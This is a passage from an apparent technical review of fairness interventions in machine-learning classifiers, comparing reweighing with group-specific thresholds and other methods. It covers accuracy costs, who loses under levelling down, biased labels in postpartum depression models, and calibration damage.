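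Group-specific thresholds require the decision-maker to know each person's group and apply a different threshold because of it, which some laws forbid. Kamiran and Calders consider this contradictory when the aim is to make decisions that do not depend on group membership. Training methods can have a similar result. *Fairness vs Performance* includes an example in which a model applies group-specific thresholds without access to group membership.

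Adjusting thresholds also costs less accuracy than changing predictions at random. Kamiran and Calders prove that the best random changes to a classifier's final predictions reduce its expected accuracy by

$$(2\,\text{accuracy} - 1) \times \text{share of the smaller group}$$

for each point taken off the demographic parity gap. With an accuracy of 85% and groups of equal size, that is 0.35 points of accuracy per point. Moving a threshold changes the least certain predictions first, so the first part of the correction is cheap. Zeng and colleagues prove that with the best thresholds, each further point costs at least as much accuracy as the one before.

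### Reweighing against other methods

In Kamiran and Calders's tests, uniform sampling did about as well as reweighing, as their shared average gradient would suggest. Both did worse than massaging and preferential sampling. For a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier, preferential sampling cut the gap on Census Income from 17.93 points to 0.11 without using sex at prediction time.

The two better methods may do better because they mostly change examples near the decision boundary, while reweighing gives every example in a cell the same weight. The comparison covers only three datasets. Each method also leaves a different gap between groups, so the charts do not show how accurate reweighing would be at the gap that massaging reached.

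Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, ran a much larger test. They compared 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets, with seven types of model and 50 random splits for each combination. The 17 include several settings of the same algorithms, so there are 12 distinct ones. The table gives average ranks among the 17, where a lower number is better:

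| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Overall error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Disparate impact remover | 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Learning fair representations | 14 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Fairness penalty (Prejudice Remover) | 7 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

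Reweighing ranked in the better half on all four measures, though it did not come first on any. Across 11 measures of predictive performance, it caused a significant loss in 27% of cases, the fewest of any method. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reweighing leaving the features and labels unchanged. That explanation is reasonable, but the disparate impact remover edits features and still ranked slightly higher on accuracy.

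They also compared each method with a crude baseline that replaces a random share of the predictions with the more common label. Reweighing improved both fairness and performance in 27% of runs, and in another 50% it achieved a better trade-off between the two than the baseline did. The combined 77% was the highest of any method. In 12% of runs, reweighing made both fairness and performance worse. Because random replacement is easy to beat, the 77% is stronger evidence that reweighing is a safe first attempt than that it is the best available method.

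The study is also a weak test of thresholds. Its equalised odds post-processing changes final labels at random without using the scores. In Kamiran and Calders's analysis, this kind of correction loses more accuracy than one that uses the scores, which probably explains part of the method's poor rank on accuracy.

### Thresholds against other methods

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether any training method beats adjusting the thresholds of an accurate model. They trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios on six datasets, most of them large and from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each scenario had 20 combinations of learner and fairness method, with 50 random settings of each.

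Comparisons between fairness methods are often unfair because the methods start from different base models and end at different equalised odds gaps. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt first "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy regardless of fairness. They then took the most accurate model on validation data and adjusted only its thresholds to reach each level of the gap. In every scenario, it matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals.

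Reweighing was not among the methods compared. The closest were the two by Agarwal and colleagues, which train on penalties set for each record. One of them took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, and neither beat the thresholds. When the model takes the group as an input, cell weights can at best imitate thresholds, so reweighing would probably not have done better. Jiang and Nachum's equal opportunity results on COMPAS also suggest this.

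The finding covers only equalised odds on tabular data, and only when the organisation may use each person's group when making decisions. Training with a fairness method could still improve the scores a model produces. On three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing was one trained with such a method.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, examined how thresholds affect starting gaps of different sizes. The study applied one tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations, two of which used the same law school data. The evaluations covered areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. When the demographic parity gap began above 20 points, thresholds reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When it began below 5 points, they increased it in 3 of 4.

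Most of the failures came from how the study measured the gap or chose the thresholds. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the study took the gap between the highest and lowest group. Narla then repeated the analysis without groups of fewer than 30 people, or with thresholds chosen on records that the model had not trained on:

| Data and model | Original gap, before and after | Check | Gap with the check, before and after |
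|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 and 71.4 points | No tiny groups | 38.5 and 18.7 points |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 and 37.3 points | No tiny groups | 30.2 and 7.8 points |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 and 36.3 points | New records | 23.5 and 0.7 points |
| Medical survey, random forest | 8.9 and 25.3 points | New records | 8.6 and 3.7 points |

The random forests had fitted their training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records did not carry over to new people. Weights can fail for the same reason, but thresholds are easier to fix because the developer can choose them again on new records without retraining the model.

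The results for small starting gaps are less convincing. The largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, but a gap already close to zero has little room to fall, so chance alone would tend to raise it.

A gap between groups can also close while results change greatly for every group. In the Lending Club data, gradient boosting flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The thresholds brought this ratio to 0.97, but they raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% defaulted. Narla notes that the tool was maximising balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight as classes, so the fairness constraint was not the only cause. FairBalance also gives positives and negatives equal total weight.

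## Who gains and who loses

Reweighing changes predictions in both groups, so improving them for one group often makes them worse for the other. Ionescu and colleagues measured this harm on simulated data in which every label is correct, so any added error is a real one.

Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people, of whom either 20% or 50% were in group A. Group B's base rate was always about 10%, while group A's was about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Each of the six combinations was simulated 3,000 times, and six learners were trained on each dataset, with and without reweighing.

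The gap in positive predictions roughly halved, for example from 4.1 to 2.1 points when group A was a minority with the higher base rate. The gap in false negative rates narrowed too, partly because the model missed more cases in the group with the higher base rate. With logistic regression, the cost to that group depended on its size:

| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed gap due to this rise |
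|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| Half | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| Majority (80%) | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

The minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, because gains in one group offset losses in the other. Among 10,000 people, the minority has about 270 cases and the majority about 800. At the study's rates, the weighted model misses about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. For people with the condition, the chance of being missed therefore changes about three times as much in the minority as in the majority.

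A minority with the lower base rate benefits from the same arithmetic. The 11.2-point fall in its false negative rate means the model missed about 16 fewer cases among the minority's 2,000 people, but it missed about 16 more among the majority's 8,000.

Small groups move furthest because the weights pull every group towards the overall base rate, which depends mostly on the larger group. If $p_B$ is group B's share of the population, then

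$$\pi_A - \pi = p_B\,(\pi_A - \pi_B).$$

A group with 20% of the people is therefore four times as far from the overall rate as the group with the other 80%. Base rates also matter. When the two groups were the same size, the false negative rate rose more if group B had the higher base rate, because more of its positives were close to the cut-off.

The pattern held for all six learners, with increases of 3.9 to 6.2 points for a minority with the higher base rate. For the decision tree, reweighing widened the gap between the groups' false negative rates from 0.3 to 4.3 points and reversed its direction.

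These figures come from one kind of data. The features were independent of each other and of the group, the cut-off was always 0.5, and there were no missing values or wrong labels. The task was also easy, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 for logistic regression. The study did not include other fairness methods or real records, so it shows who is likely to lose but cannot be used to predict how much they would lose in a particular hospital or bank.

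### The price in accuracy

Larger corrections do reduce accuracy. For a classifier that starts with no errors, the formula by Kamiran and Calders for the cost of demographic parity simplifies to:

$$\text{accuracy lost} = \text{share of the smaller group} \times \text{reduction in the gap}.$$

The proof for this case first shows that only two kinds of error are worth making: false positives in the disadvantaged group and false negatives in the favoured one. One such error in a group of $n$ people narrows the gap by $1/n$, so an error in the smaller group narrows it more.

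Suppose 1,000 people are split into groups of 300 and 700 whose base rates differ by 20 points. Closing the gap in positive prediction rates by changing only the smaller group's predictions requires 60 errors, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 94%. Changing only the larger group's predictions requires 140 errors. If the number of positive predictions must stay the same, as when a bank has a fixed loan budget, each false positive in one group requires a false negative in the other. Closing the gap then requires 84 errors in total, or 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 points of accuracy per point of the gap.

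The most accurate solution without a fixed budget puts all 60 errors in the smaller group. If that group is the disadvantaged one, 60 of its members with negative labels get a positive prediction. If it is the favoured group, 60 of its members lose a correct positive prediction and nobody in the larger group gains.

Real classifiers can close part of a gap with less loss of accuracy, because moving a threshold changes the least certain predictions first. Changing the prediction for someone with a true probability $p$ adds $|2p-1|$ errors on average, which is 0.04 at 52% and 0.8 at 90%. With Zeng and colleagues' thresholds for demographic parity, closing the next point of the gap lowers accuracy by $t$ points, where $t$ is the strength of the correction. In the example, $t$ starts at zero and reaches 0.3 only when everyone in the smaller group gets the same prediction. Kamiran and Calders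 tested three learners on the Census Income data and found that corrections based on scores kept considerably more accuracy than random changes.

Comparing a weighted model with an unweighted one does not show a developer whether a better compromise between fairness and accuracy exists. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best possible compromise using only each person's group and soft label, the probability $p$ that the person is positive. Without a fairness constraint, the lowest possible error is the average, across people, of the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. For three people with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, that is (10% + 40% + 20%)/3, or about 23%. For each strength of correction, the method then calculates the group thresholds, the expected error and the remaining gap between groups.

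On synthetic data, an image dataset and Adult, almost all the methods they tested, including that of Agarwal and colleagues, had errors above the estimated limit. The exception, for demographic parity, was an algorithm that calculates a different and looser limit. Many of the methods also made more errors than necessary when the fairness constraint had no effect. Some of the error that seems to come from the constraint may therefore come from a poorly fitted model.

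The estimate's accuracy depends on the soft labels. For Adult, these came from a logistic regression, and overconfident probabilities would make the limit look too low. Small groups also require more data. In the bound for demographic parity thresholds, the main term is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the group's share, so a group of 10% needs 16 times as many records as a group of 20%.

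### Parity by making one group worse off

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to "levelling down", which means reaching parity by worsening results for the better-off group without helping anyone else. They imagine a model for lung cancer risk that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital first flags more Black patients as high-risk, until further changes would reduce accuracy too much. It can then close the rest of the gap by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

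The problem arises because fairness measures require equal rates but do not say how good those rates should be. Developers usually pick the most accurate model among those with nearly equal rates, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad. In the 200-person population from the background section, the classifier finds 80% of positives in group A and 60% in group B. With the ROC curves given earlier, a developer could equalise these rates in two ways:

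| Correction | Change in true positives | Change in false positives | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise group B to 80% | +4 | +20 | +16 |
| Lower group A to 60% | −10 | −6 | +4 |

If positives are cancers, the second option misses ten more and finds no new ones, yet it is the more accurate of the two.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, including AIF360's reweighing. The gaps narrowed because rates improved for the disadvantaged group and worsened for the other. They acknowledge that this does not prove the losses were avoidable, but they object that toolkits report only the difference between groups, so users cannot see which group became worse off. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering the average true positive rate in every group.

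The most convincing reply is that some goods are scarce. If a bank can make only 100 loans, more loans for one group mean fewer for the other, so the loss does benefit someone. Kamiran and Calders have such cases in mind when they assume that the overall share of positive predictions should stay the same. The reply is much weaker for diagnosis, where finding one patient's cancer seldom requires missing another's.

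Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, even if nobody benefits. They would see some good in abolishing public housing to end unequal access to it. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can see levelling down as better in one respect but worse overall. Others defend equality for its effects, such as less stigma or envy. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that such benefits can justify levelling down when no group gains directly, and argue that levelling down may itself increase stigma and weaken solidarity.

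Their alternative is "levelling up", which sets a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equality. Sample weights can do this if the model takes the group as an input. With the same ROC curves, a weight of 6 on group B's positives and 1 on everyone else gives both groups a true positive rate of 80%, but produces 20 more false positives than before. Reweighing cannot adjust only one group, because its formula always raises the threshold for the group with the higher base rate and lowers it for the other.

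### When the recorded labels are wrong

A correction that looks harmful may be an improvement if the labels are biased. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group B are truly positive, the same share as in group A, but the records show only 20 of those 50, chosen at random. A person in group B whose true probability of being positive is $q$ then has a recorded probability of $0.4q$, which is never above 40%. An ideal unweighted model with a cut-off of 50% would therefore give nobody in group B a positive prediction.

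| Weights | Threshold in group A | Recorded threshold in group B | Equivalent true threshold in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | Out of reach |
| Reweighing | 65% | 32% | 79% |
| FairBalance | 50% | 20% | 50% |

FairBalance happens to give the most accurate thresholds for both groups. Reweighing corrects part of the error in group B but adds errors in group A, whose labels were correct. If group B's true base rate were 20%, however, FairBalance would add errors instead of removing them. The recorded counts and the weights would be the same, so no one could tell the two situations apart from the four counts.

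Tests on the recorded labels can also be misleading. When the weighted model correctly identifies an unrecorded case, the test counts it as a false positive, so measured accuracy may fall while true accuracy rises.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain kinds of label bias, training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the most accurate classifier for the true labels. In the simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019), fairness and accuracy could improve together when accuracy was measured on unbiased labels. These results depend on how the bias arose, which a developer seldom knows. Ionescu and colleagues recommend reweighing mainly where positive predictions should be equally common in both groups and there is evidence that past decisions favoured one group and disadvantaged the other.

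### Postpartum depression

Research on postpartum depression shows how much the effects of reweighting depend on the labels, because health services miss many cases and miss a larger share in some groups than in others. The review *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* describes a study of 655 US women in which the odds of early symptoms were 2.16 times as high for Black women as for white women, and 1.89 times as high for Hispanic women. It also reports racial differences in whose depression is recognised and treated. The ranking differs in *Neighborhood Disadvantage, Race and Ethnicity, and Postpartum Depression*, a study of 122,995 people in Northern California, where Black patients had the highest risk but Hispanic and Asian patients had a lower risk than white patients.

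Three groups of researchers tested reweighing on prediction models for this condition:

| Study | Label | Group with more recorded cases | Before reweighing | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Clinically recognised depression | White women | Black women flagged at 0.31 times the white rate | 0.79 times |
| Wong and colleagues | Positive screening result | Minority patients | Minority patients flagged 23.8 points more often | 2.2 points more often |
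| Liu and colleagues | Depression in medical records | White women | Other women flagged at 0.40 times the white rate | 0.49 times |

Park, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, used insurance claims from 573,634 women on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. White women had about twice the odds of a recognised case that Black women had. With logistic regression, reweighing shrank the gap in true positive rates from 19 points to 2. Removing race from the model did less. It left a 5-point gap, and Black women were flagged at 0.61 times the rate of white women. If doctors had overlooked many Black women's cases, reweighing probably moved the predictions closer to the truth.

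*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used questionnaire results as labels instead of diagnoses. The data covered 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screens everyone after a live birth. Minority patients were more likely to screen positive, and without weights the models missed a smaller share of their cases, with a false negative rate 18.4 percentage points lower than for white patients. With reweighing, the rate was 1.8 points higher than for white patients. Wong and colleagues warn that this may bias the models against patients whom health services already underdiagnose. Reweighing lowered predictions for minority patients in this study and raised them in the other because the labels differed.

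*Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) describes a model being prepared for use in a New York health system. In the system's 2019 data, reweighing lowered the share of cases found from 95% to 66%. Across three datasets and three versions of the weights, the share was 64% to 73%, compared with 95% to 97% originally. A model retrained without race found 94% of cases in each dataset and brought the ratio of positive predictions in 2019 to 0.49, the same as with reweighing. The team chose the retrained model, partly because reviewers doubted that clinicians could interpret race as a reason for a high score.

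Reweighing alone probably did not cause such a large drop, and the retraining may have changed something else as well. Reweighing's formula leaves the overall base rate unchanged, but judging by the reported figures, the share of patients flagged fell from about 19% to 9%. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.96, so lowering the cut-off from the 0.3 used in these tests would probably recover many of the missed cases.

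Wong et al. and Liu et al. also report results for broad comparisons with white patients. If Black patients have a higher risk than white patients and Asian patients have a lower one, a single weight for all non-white patients with the same label will move one of these groups in the wrong direction.

### Damage to calibration

A clinician may read a score of 65% as a 65% risk, but weighting breaks that link within groups. In the example from the section on demographic parity, where a test result is the only feature besides the group, reweighing produces these scores:

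| Test result | Weighted score | True share, group A | True share, group B | True share, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 78% | 47% | 65% |
| Low | 17% | 27% | 9% | 17% |

The scores understate the risk in group A and overstate it in group B, but a calibration check on everyone together would not detect this. The hospital data of Liu and colleagues show a related effect. Before reweighing, flagged non-white patients in 2020 were 4 percentage points more likely than flagged white patients to have recorded depression. After reweighing, they were 12 points less likely. Some of the apparent false alarms may be patients whose depression was not recorded, so part of this difference could come from the labels.

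Developers of clinical models often recalibrate scores for ordinary reasons. *Postpartum depression*, a study of risk prediction in new mothers, did so because its models overpredicted risk. After reweighing, each group has to be recalibrated separately. If the model takes the group as an input, subtracting each group's known shift is enough.

Whether the repaired scores keep the fairness gain depends on the cut-off. With a single cut-off of 50%, people in group B with a high result lose their positive predictions, and the demographic parity gap rises from 15 points back to 45. To keep the weighted decisions, the developer has to apply cut-offs of 65% in group A and 32% in group B. The hospital then has accurate probabilities and the smaller gap, but it openly uses different cut-offs for the two groups. If base rates differ, the groups' average scores cannot stay equal after the repair.

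If the model does not take the group as an input, subtracting a fixed shift for each group cannot correct its predicted probabilities. Developers can instead train a second, unweighted model for the probabilities and keep the weighted one for decisions. Clinicians would then sometimes see a patient flagged as high-risk with a lower stated probability than a patient who was not flagged.
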